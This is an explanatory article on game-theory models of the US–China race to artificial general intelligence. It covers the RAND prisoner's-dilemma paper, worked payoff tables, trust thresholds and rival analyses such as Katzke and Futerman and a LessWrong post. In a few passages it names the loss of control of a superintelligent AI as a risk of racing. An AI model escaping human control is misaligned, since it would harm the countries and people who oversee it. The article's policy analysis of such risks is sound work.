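# The race to artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma between countries

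## What is a prisoner's dilemma, and why apply it to AGI?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did so. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and researchers have applied it to problems from arms races to paying for public goods. In December 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, applied it to the race between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. They asked when two countries, most obviously the United States and China, would both hurry towards AGI at the expense of safety even though both would prefer that neither hurried.

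### The two prisoners

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates the dilemma with two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, whom the police hold in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each must decide without knowing what the other has done.

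If Cinque stays silent, Tanya goes free by confessing and gets a token sentence by staying silent. If he confesses, she gets early parole by confessing too and a long sentence by staying silent. Either way, she should confess. Cinque faces the same choice, so both confess, and both spend longer in prison than if they had both stayed silent.

Game theorists call silence "cooperating" (with the other prisoner, that is, and not with the police) and confession "defecting". They also have names for the four results a player can get. The temptation payoff goes to someone who defects alone. The reward is what each player gets when both cooperate, the punishment is what each gets when both defect, and the sucker's payoff goes to someone who cooperates alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when both players rank the four in this order:

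temptation > reward > punishment > sucker's payoff

Defecting is the better choice against someone who cooperates, because temptation is higher than reward, and against someone who defects, because punishment is higher than the sucker's payoff. But reward is higher than punishment, so two players who both defect do worse than if they had both cooperated. The dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs, not the size of the gaps between them, so the same structure can appear in a police station and in a dispute over missiles.

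### Four terms from game theory

A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best for a player whatever the other player does. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer Rose's red one, Rose would prefer his blue one, and both prefer two caps to one. Whether or not Rose hands hers over, Bill does better by keeping his own, and the same is true for Rose, so the swap they both want never happens. Bill needs to know only his own preferences to reach this conclusion. Even if he were certain that Rose would give him her cap, he would still do better to keep his, so trust alone does not solve the problem.

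A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping right is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched sides alone would cause a crash. Both keeping left is also an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In the story of the prisoners, the only equilibrium is for both to confess.

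An *expected payoff* is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-four chance of winning $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected payoff of $25. Game theorists usually assume that a rational player prefers the choice with the higher expected payoff. Analyses of a race use expected payoffs because nobody knows at the start who will win.

The last term is the *coordination game*, which here means a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect if the other defects. The standard example is Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so he leaves only if he suspects that someone else is about to. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which everyone hunts the stag and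 a worse one in which everyone chases rabbits.

In a stag hunt, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains more from mutual cooperation than from defecting while the other cooperates. Some writers on AI prefer to call the stag hunt a "trust dilemma", including Katzke and Futerman (2024), who argue that it describes international competition over superintelligent AI better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

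### From a RAND experiment to the arms race

The prisoner's dilemma originated at RAND, which recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to think about military strategy. Two of them, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, wanted to know whether real people would reach a Nash equilibrium. In January 1950 they had two people play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row, for pennies (Roth, 1993, *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*). If both players had always defected, which was the equilibrium, one would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents over the whole session. Constant cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents, much more than at the equilibrium but well short of full cooperation.

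Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the view that people tend to choose Nash equilibria. Nash disagreed, in comments that Flood printed with the results. He wrote that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one large game in which each can react to what the other has done. His objection still matters because a prediction about a single choice does not necessarily apply to a long relationship, even when the payoffs in each round are identical.

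Albert Tucker, a mathematician, added the story about prisoners a few months later to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. He probably didn't coin the name, although writers often credit him with it, as the RAND researchers do in their 2025 report. His handout from May 1950, which Rasmusen (2005) tracked down by writing to him, is titled "A Two-Person Dilemma". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the phrase "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

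The economist Thomas Schelling began applying game theory to the nuclear arms race in the mid-1950s. According to the Nobel Prize's *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* (2005), he thought a strategist could make considerable progress just by diagramming both sides' options and working out the result in each case. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) used two-by-two tables to analyse trust, promises and the danger that each side might strike first for fear that the other was about to. In 1971, Glenn Snyder published an article on the prisoner's dilemma and chicken as models of international politics. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and a collision is the worst result for both.

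*A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) found almost no evidence that game theory shaped American nuclear strategy, though many writers have claimed it did. Only two of the 177 nuclear strategists outside government covered by an earlier survey were mathematicians. RAND's game models of the period dealt mostly with military tactics. With a couple of exceptions, serious game models of international strategy arrived only in the later 1960s, after strategists had settled the main ideas about deterrence. The arms race is therefore a better precedent for analysing a rivalry as a game than for governments acting on the analysis.

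*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), a political science paper, is the work closest to this question. A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. This can lead to an arms race even if neither side wants a fight.

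Jervis compared the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma to separate two reasons for arming. In a stag hunt, a state arms only because it fears that the other will, while in a prisoner's dilemma it also arms because it would gain by being the only one with the weapon. He argued that four changes to the payoffs would make restraint more likely in either case: larger gains from mutual cooperation, a smaller gain from cheating, greater harm from a mutual race, and less harm to a side that is cheated. Restraint is also more likely if each side expects the other to cooperate.

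He thought fear of being cheated contributed most to the security dilemma, and the American argument over the hydrogen bomb illustrates why. The two sides disagreed about how bad the sucker's payoff was. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

O'Neill credits Jervis with drawing attention to the stag hunt when most game theorists either had not heard of it or thought it trivial because one of its equilibria is ideal for everyone. O'Neill remarked that governments apparently end up in the bad equilibrium anyway. During the 1980s, political scientists also wrote extensively about arms races as prisoner's dilemmas that the same two rivals play repeatedly.

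### The RAND report on AGI

People who favour building AGI quickly often say that if we don't build it, they will, and that this would be worse. "They" may be a competing company but is most often China. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, though the description is disputed, as the title shows. The argument works only if building is the better choice whatever the other side does, which is a claim we can write down and check.

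*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) aims to put an existing policy debate into a simple mathematical form so that policymakers and the general public can compare strategies. Lisa Abraham is an economist, Joshua Kavner an information scientist and Alvin Moon a mathematician. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence started the work on its own initiative and paid for it out of operating income and gifts, including gifts from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. It announced the study in its newsletter on 4 December 2025.

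The paper defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and that breaks with existing AI so that its payoffs differ materially from those of current applications. The second condition lets the paper model AGI as a prize that arrives at a particular moment and that one country reaches first. The winner might gain new markets, influence over technical standards, and strategic or military leverage. The dangers it considers include an AGI that nobody controls, its use by non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, and a crisis between great powers that turns into war.

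In the model, each country either develops AGI at an ordinary pace while keeping resources on reducing its risks, or accelerates by moving resources away from that work. When the advantage from racing outweighs the added danger, each country does best to accelerate whatever its rival does, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. If the danger is greater, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and a country will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

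The report describes two games, a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, although its title mentions only the first. Abraham and colleagues do not measure the advantage or the danger, and do not claim to know which game the United States and China are in.

### What a model like this can and cannot show

Drawing the two-by-two table makes it hard to overlook any of the four possible outcomes. A footnote in Jervis's article describes a case where one was overlooked. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain built alone, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the two railways would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money. The memorandum recommended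 building but, as Jervis noticed, left out the case in which neither side built a railway.

An analyst using a model like this has to list every combination of choices. The model then shows what follows if the players have the incentives it assumes, but it cannot show that they have those incentives. Even after filling in the fourth cell, the army would still have needed to find out how much a Russian railway threatened India and whether Russia wanted to build one.

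Abraham and colleagues call their model mathematically neutral. That is a fair description of the algebra, which comes out the same for hawks and doves, but not of the set-up. As O'Neill stresses, the modeller, not game theory, determines who the players are and what they want. Abraham and colleagues chose two countries with identical payoffs and the same view of the risks, and assumed that governments steer what their companies do. They say that other choices could change the result, and suggest unequal countries, differing perceptions and private firms as subjects for later work.

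Even if the payoffs are correct, people may not behave as the game predicts. Flood and Dresher set the payoffs exactly, and their two players still departed from the equilibrium. A government has more at stake than those players, who played for pennies, and may calculate more carefully, but its leaders change and it must answer to the public.

Katzke and Futerman show that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. They start from assumptions that a supporter of racing might well accept: superintelligent AI would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put their own survival first. On those assumptions, they argue, a race raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and each side does better by cooperating if it can trust the other. For the race to be a prisoner's dilemma, arriving first would have to be worth more, or hurrying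 would have to be less dangerous, than Katzke and Futerman suppose.

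## Why would each country race when both would be safer holding back?

Abraham and colleagues weigh the advantage of racing against its danger using four quantities: the value of arriving first, the value of arriving second, the effect of speed on the odds of arriving first, and the danger that speed adds. In their model, a country has two separate reasons to race, and greater danger weakens only one of them.

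### The rules of the game

Each country chooses once between developing AGI at the ordinary pace (the *baseline* strategy) and speeding up at the expense of safety work (the *accelerated* strategy). Abraham and colleagues mention that Sergey Brin pushed Google's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race, but longer hours would count as acceleration in their model only if they came at the expense of safety work.

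In the RAND model, a country that holds back keeps working on AGI but does not cut corners. Exactly one of the two countries will develop AGI whatever they choose, so an agreement to hold back would not prevent it. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a different game, in which nobody builds the technology if both sides hold back.

In the game that Abraham and colleagues describe, the two countries are identical and have the same information. Each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen, and neither has any other moves. A country can get ahead of its rival but cannot sabotage it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, also starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, between the United States and China, but its dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

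### Two prizes, a chance and a cost

The country that develops AGI first receives a prize, A. This includes everything it expects to gain from building and using the technology, discounted to present value and adjusted for uncertainty. The other country receives a smaller prize, B, from adopting its rival's AGI.

Because B is greater than zero, the loser of the race still gets something. Many people who talk about an AI race assume instead that the loser gets nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's slogan of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) puts the second prize at roughly zero, arguing that the first country's AGI would dominate every field from research to warfare.

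If both countries accelerate or both hold back, each has an even chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets there first with probability x, which is between zero and one half, so accelerating improves a country's odds but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

The last quantity is the shared cost, c, which both countries bear when AGI arrives if at least one of them accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. Rendall and colleagues also count being overtaken by a rival among the risks of a race, but c excludes that danger because the model already includes it in the odds.

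The model subtracts c in full from both countries' payoffs even if the careful country builds AGI first. This is one of its more debatable assumptions. The amount subtracted is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do.

c is an *expected* cost, meaning a probability multiplied by a loss. Suppose that acceleration adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each country 200. Then c is 10. An extra 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 also makes c equal to 10, and the model treats the two cases as identical, although a government might well not.

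These risks add to any danger that remains when both countries are careful. Abraham and colleagues describe AGI from the baseline strategy as lower-risk, which does not mean it is safe. Because c disappears when neither country accelerates, A and B must already include any danger that remains in that case.

Abraham and colleagues use only algebraic symbols. The worked example here has A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.2 and c = 10, which are illustrative values and not estimates.

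### Working out the four outcomes

If both countries keep to the baseline, each has a 50 percent chance of the first prize and a 50 percent chance of the second. Nobody has accelerated, so there is no shared cost:

0.5A + 0.5B = 50 + 10 = 60

If one country accelerates alone, it arrives first with probability 1 − x, or 80 percent. It has a 20 percent chance of ending up with the second prize, and it pays the shared cost either way:

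(1 − x)A + xB − c = 80 + 4 − 10 = 74

The careful country in the same race has the opposite odds and pays the same cost:

xA + (1 − x)B − c = 20 + 16 − 10 = 26

If both accelerate, neither is faster than the other and the odds return to 50-50, but both now pay c:

0.5A + 0.5B − c = 50 + 10 − 10 = 50

The table gives one country's expected payoff in each case. The rival's table looks exactly the same from its own side.

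| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B = 60 | xA + (1 − x)B − c = 26 |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c = 74 | 0.5A + 0.5B − c = 50 |

In each column, a country gets the higher number by accelerating: 74 rather than 60 if its rival is careful, and 50 rather than 26 if its rival accelerates. With these numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries accelerate and get 50 each when they could have had 60 each by being careful.

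### Greed and fear

Suppose first that the rival is holding back. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of arriving first from 50 to 80 percent. Arriving first instead of second is worth A − B, or 80, so an extra 30 percent chance of it is worth 24. Call this the gain from accelerating, g:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.3 × 80 = 24

The country also creates the shared cost of 10, but it still comes out 14 ahead, with 74 instead of 60.

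Now suppose the rival is racing. Accelerating raises a country's chance of arriving first from 20 to 50 percent, and this gain of 30 percentage points is again worth 24. But accelerating now brings no added loss, because the rival's decision has already imposed c on both countries. Even a government that cares a great deal about catastrophe would accelerate, since its own restraint would not make anyone safer. Tan applies similar reasoning to a race already under way, in which the shared catastrophe does not affect either side's decision about when to deploy.

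Social scientists call these two incentives "greed" and "fear". *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) defines greed as what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear as what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Both terms refer to differences between payoffs, not emotions. Here greed is 14 and fear is 24. In the RAND model, greed is g − c and fear is g, so fear is always larger by c.

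With these numbers, a country would race even against a rival that it knew to be careful, because it would get 74 by racing and 60 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues therefore expect attempts to agree on mutual restraint to fail in this case. Fear is the other reason to race, and the only one RAND mentioned when it announced the study in its newsletter. It wrote that each country might push ahead because slowing down could give the other a decisive edge.

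Still, the worked example, in which a country's incentive to race rises from 14 to 24 when its rival races, is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). According to the report, countries may have to trade progress in AI against safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think that others are not taking comparable measures.

There is some experimental evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in pairs and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development for at least five rounds. An Unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a larger immediate reward, but raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent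 in the previous round. Players also tended to take more risks when behind, although that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

I would not rely heavily on these findings, which the researchers call exploratory because neither of their preregistered hypotheses held up. The experiment also differs from the RAND model in that the risk fell only on the player who took it, so someone facing a reckless opponent could still stay safe by choosing Safe. A country in the RAND model cannot protect itself by holding back, so it has even less reason to do so against a racing rival. However, the experiment had many rounds, so a player who copied an Unsafe opponent may have been retaliating rather than worrying about losing.

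Other research has not settled whether greed or fear matters more to people. Kitts and colleagues report that several studies found people more sensitive to greed than to fear, while others found that either could undermine cooperation. Perfectly rational players of a one-shot game would race as long as both incentives were above zero.

### What both countries get for the danger

The two prizes add up to 120 whoever wins them, so when one country races alone, the 24 it gains comes entirely out of its rival's expected share. Each country also loses 10 because of the race. The racing country ends up 14 better off and its rival 34 worse off, at 26 instead of 60, which is a combined loss of 20.

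When the rival accelerates too, it regains the 24 it had lost. Each country again has a 50 percent chance of arriving first, the same as if both had been careful, but each is 10 worse off because both have accepted the full added danger.

This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that AGI is worth no more if it arrives sooner. Supporters of racing disagree. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists among their arguments that AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, benefits that would be better to have early. If each country gained 4 from earlier arrival when both raced, the net loss from racing would fall from 10 to 6. If each gained more than 10, both would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, and there would be no dilemma. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c in their appendix and dismiss it as implausible for AGI.

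They also assume that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one, though they acknowledge that changing this could change the game. It would take a fair amount of extra danger to remove the incentive to follow a racing rival. Suppose that a second racer raised the shared loss from 10 to 20. A country facing a racing rival would gain 24 by racing too and lose an additional 10, so it would still race, and both would end up with 40. It would do better by staying out only if its entry added more than 24 to the shared loss, and the game would then become chicken.

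### The condition for a dilemma

The order of payoffs that defines a prisoner's dilemma gives three inequalities, which Abraham and colleagues number A.1 to A.3:

- A.1, temptation above reward: (1 − x)A + xB − c > 0.5A + 0.5B
- A.2, reward above punishment: 0.5A + 0.5B > 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- A.3, punishment above the sucker's payoff: 0.5A + 0.5B − c > xA + (1 − x)B − c

A.2 says only that c is greater than zero, which is true by assumption. In A.3, c appears on both sides and cancels, leaving (0.5 − x)(A − B) > 0. This holds whenever speed helps and the first prize is larger than the second. That leaves A.1. Moving the prizes to one side and the cost to the other gives:

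(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

In other words, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when g is greater than c. In the worked example, 24 is greater than 10.

The explanation in the RAND appendix contains a labelling mistake. Abraham and colleagues write that A.2 and A.3 make racing the better choice whatever the other country does, and that A.3 creates the dilemma. In fact, A.1 makes racing better when the other country holds back, and A.3 makes it better when the other country races. A.2 creates the dilemma, because it ranks mutual restraint above mutual racing. The appendix's final condition is correct.

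The condition depends on the gap between the prizes, not their size. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but we can't use that total to determine whether countries have a reason to race. If A were 1,000 and B were 920, the gap would still be 80 and g would still be 24. If A stayed at 100 and the second prize, B, fell from 20 to zero, as Tan supposes, g would rise to 30. The claim that the winner takes everything is therefore more relevant here than a forecast of enormous benefits for everyone, because only the first describes the gap.

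Because the RAND model derives its payoffs, a critic can examine the assumptions behind them, such as whether speed really adds 30 percentage points to a country's chances or whether second place is really worth so little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also draw the race as a prisoner's dilemma, to illustrate the pro-racing view that they go on to attack, but they simply choose the payoffs. They give each side 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for being the only one to hold back, and they warn readers to pay attention only to the order. These numbers are enough to show what a dilemma looks like, but they give no reasons that someone could examine if they doubted that racing alone is better than mutual restraint.

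When g is greater than c, some of the model's other assumptions don't matter. A government needs to know only its own preferences, like Bill with his cap in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It would do best to accelerate even if it were completely wrong about how its rival sees the race. Letting one country choose first wouldn't help either. The second country would accelerate whatever the first did, and the first, expecting this, would accelerate too. Beliefs about the rival matter only if c is greater than g, because racing against a careful rival is then no longer the better choice.

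With a g of 24, the countries would tolerate a lot of danger before reaching that point. If a catastrophe would cost each of them 200, twice the value of the first prize, each would still race as long as racing added less than 12 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Just below that limit, mutual racing would leave each country with slightly more than 36, compared with 60 if both held back.

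## When does holding back become a stable choice?

Holding back becomes a stable choice once the shared cost, c, exceeds the gain from accelerating, g, but only for a country that expects its rival to hold back too.

### The coordination game

Suppose acceleration adds 15 percentage points, rather than 5, to the chance of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 200. This raises c from 10 to 30. The rest of the worked example stays the same, with A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.2 and g = 24.

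Two careful countries still get 60 each, because c applies only if at least one country races. A country that races alone gets 80 + 4 − 30 = 54, while its careful rival gets 20 + 16 − 30 = 6. If both race, each gets 60 − 30 = 30.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to baseline | 60 | 6 |
| Country accelerates | 54 | 30 |

A country that races against a careful rival now ends up 6 worse off than if it were careful too, so greed is no longer a reason to race. Fear is as strong a reason as before, because a country facing a racing rival still gains 24 by racing too. If both countries are careful, or both are racing, neither gains by changing its choice alone, so the game has two Nash equilibria. Abraham and colleagues call this the coordination game, and it has the same structure as Rousseau's stag hunt.

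In this model, the bad equilibrium, where both countries race, remains however great the danger is. If the danger, c, were 1,000, two racing countries would get −940 each, but a country that stopped alone would get −964. This follows from the assumption that one racing country is enough to create the full danger, so stopping while the other country races brings no safety.

Whether c > g depends on x, the slow country's chance of arriving first, which is hard to estimate. But x cannot be less than zero, so g can never be more than half of A − B, which is 40 in the example. If c is above 40, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, even if a slow country has no chance of beating a racing one. If speed matters less, x is higher and a smaller c is enough. With x at 0.4, c only has to be above 8.

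### How much trust restraint requires

Abraham and colleagues write that mutual restraint is then as stable as mutual racing, but that the countries have to settle on it from the start. They do not calculate how confident each country would need to be, though this can be worked out from their payoffs.

Let t be the probability a country assigns to its rival holding back. With c at 30, the country expects 60t + 6(1 − t) from holding back and 54t + 30(1 − t) from racing. Both equal 49.2 when t is 80 percent, and below that the country does better to race.

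The general rule is simple. Racing adds g to a country's expected prize whatever the rival does. It adds c to the danger only if the rival is holding back, because a racing rival has already imposed that cost. The expected added danger is therefore tc, and a country does best to hold back when tc > g, or:

t > g/c

This ratio is the trust threshold. At c = 30 it is 24/30, or 80 percent, and at c = 60 it falls to 40 percent. At c = 25, which is barely high enough for a coordination game, it is 96 percent. In a prisoner's dilemma, g is larger than c, so the threshold is above 100 percent and no amount of trust is enough.

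The threshold is high at c = 30 because a country loses 24 by holding back against a racing rival, but only 6 by racing against a rival that holds back. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the odds that the rival will also hold back are better than four to one.

So two countries can both race even though both prefer mutual restraint and would keep to it once they reached it. Suppose each government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other will hold back. Each expects 46.8 from racing and 43.8 from restraint, so both race and get 30 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 60. Mutual racing leaves each country 30 worse off, compared with 10 in the prisoner's dilemma.

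A government also has to consider how much its rival trusts it. Even if Washington were certain that Beijing preferred mutual restraint, it might still expect Beijing to race because Beijing doubted Washington. Promises do little to help, because a country that plans to race also has reason to promise restraint. It gets 54 if its rival holds back and 30 if its rival races too. Abraham and colleagues therefore put their hopes in verification, which would let each side see what the other was doing. It would also help if one country could hold back first, visibly and permanently. The other would then hold back too, because it would get 60 instead of the 54 it would get by racing, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would race.

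Game theorists call an equilibrium "risk-dominant" if playing its strategy is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. In the worked example, mutual racing is risk-dominant for any c between 24 and 48. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), a theoretical study of cooperation, notes that a population playing a stag hunt may end up in mutual defection even though cooperation would leave everyone better off.

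Trust also matters in a richer model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms, which could also stand for countries, decide when to stop developing a technology that might cause a disaster and wipe out all their profits. Once the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria. With enough trust, a firm is willing to stop first in the hope that its rival will follow, so two reasonable firms are unlikely to race for ever.

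Something similar happens in the one-shot game. At c = 30, a perceived chance of more than 20 percent that the rival will race no matter what is enough to rule out mutual restraint, even if both governments are in fact reasonable.

### Is the real race like this?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that holding back is a stable choice, at least for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that even if supporters of an American race are right that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, a race would bring three dangers.

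One risk of racing is war. A superintelligence that could defeat any army would also threaten to disable other countries' nuclear deterrents. China would then have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the United States finished building one, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict small. If China could steal the research, it might not need to attack, but the United States would lose the lead it was racing for. Katzke and Futerman doubt that secrecy would solve these problems, because a project of that size would be hard to hide. China might hold off if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

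Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to make loss of control more likely and more harmful. A country would get a decisive lead only if its AI improved very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. If control failed, the country would face a system stronger than its own armed forces. They do not estimate the probability of losing control.

The last danger arises if people succeed in controlling a superintelligence. The few in charge of it, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, which weakens the case for racing to protect liberal democracy.

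For Katzke and Futerman's argument to work, a country must prefer mutual restraint to racing *alone*. Showing that a race would be terrible for everyone doesn't establish this, because that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. The three dangers they describe are relevant, since a lone racer could also provoke an attack, lose control of its AI or suffer a coup.

It is less clear how much trust their version of the game requires. They write that a state would hold back if it could trust its rival "to even a limited extent", and that the necessary level of trust falls as the gap between the good and bad equilibria widens. In the RAND model this gap is c, so g/c also falls as the gap widens. They illustrate their game with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (The first number in each cell of their table has to be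 the column player's, or the game would not be a trust dilemma.) With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will.

However, they also give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. They rate Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, so the United States builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. The example leaves out war and domestic upheaval, which would lower that threshold, but 90 percent certainty requires much more than limited trust.

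Assuming a decisive advantage raises c by making catastrophe worse, but it also raises g by widening the gap between winning and losing. If the gap grew tenfold, from 80 to 800, g would rise to 240, and the shared cost would have to exceed 240 for holding back to be stable. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that the danger is larger than supporters of racing admit, but they do not show that it grows faster than the gap between winning and losing.

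### A crossover point

In the 2026 LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, tries to find the point at which the game changes. He gives winning with a controllable AI the value W and losing to a rival's controllable AI the value −W. If the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability P(doom), everyone gets D, a large negative number. If neither side builds the AI, nothing changes and both get zero.

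A side that builds alone therefore expects (1 − P(doom)) × W − P(doom) × |D|, where |D| is the size of the loss. It prefers mutual restraint if this is less than zero. Rearranging gives:

P(doom) > W / (W + |D|)

The algebra is correct. The crossover is at 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen considers the nine-to-one ratio fairly conservative. He notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more, and concludes that, by the estimates of the people building AI, an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible as far as the game theory goes.

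His result assumes that a side that builds alone is certain to succeed, that the first superintelligence decides everything that follows, and that two builders create no more danger than one. Most importantly, it assumes that restraint means not building at all. P(doom) is then the whole danger of superintelligence, while c in the RAND model is only the danger that haste adds. If careful development carried an 8 percent chance of doom and hasty development 10 percent, only the extra 2 points would count towards c. Estimates like Amodei's and Musk's therefore provide much stronger support for an agreement not to build than for an agreement to build slowly.

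An agreement that is barely feasible would also be fragile. If we apply the trust calculation to Papenhausen's payoffs, in which doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, then at a P(doom) of 10 percent a side would need complete confidence that its rival would hold back. At 20 percent it would need 44 percent confidence. Papenhausen shows that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad losing is, so fear of a rival's victory can never turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the trust required does rise as losing gets worse. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, a side would need 71 percent confidence rather than 44. Papenhausen says verification and assurance are the hard part.

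Some AI leaders have described preferences that fit a stag hunt. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both men run companies, though, and the players in the RAND model are governments.

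### The case that it is still a dilemma

Leaders who think the danger is small will not see the race as a stag hunt, whatever the true probability. In a 2026 memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, the American defence chief Pete Hegseth told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He was writing about the military's adoption of AI, not about AGI, but a government that weighed AGI the same way would put g above c.

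Others think the prize is large enough to outweigh even a serious danger. One reader of Papenhausen's post objected that winning could be as good as doom would be bad, since the winner might shape the whole future. The reader added that for an individual leader, superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. If W equals |D|, the crossover moves to 50 percent. Hunter Ash, whom Papenhausen quotes, takes roughly this position. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them and so keep the ability to retaliate, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would have no way to respond to a rival's success, so Ash thinks P(doom) would have to be well above 50 percent for restraint to make sense.

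Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher also quoted in the post, expects governments to take the dangers of AGI seriously only when they also understand its economic and military value. If so, warnings might fail to turn a dilemma into a coordination game, because anything that raised a government's estimate of c would also raise its estimate of g. He also thinks that in a close race, either side could break an agreement and reach superintelligence before the other could respond.

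Neither side has measured the quantities its argument depends on. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues only that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests under certain conditions. It treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question. Whether greater danger encourages restraint at all is also disputed, since in Tan's model of preemption it may not.

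### Deadlock and other games

A leader who thought the danger was very low might see the race as a *deadlock* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side prefers to race whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Neither would want a treaty even if the other were certain to keep it.

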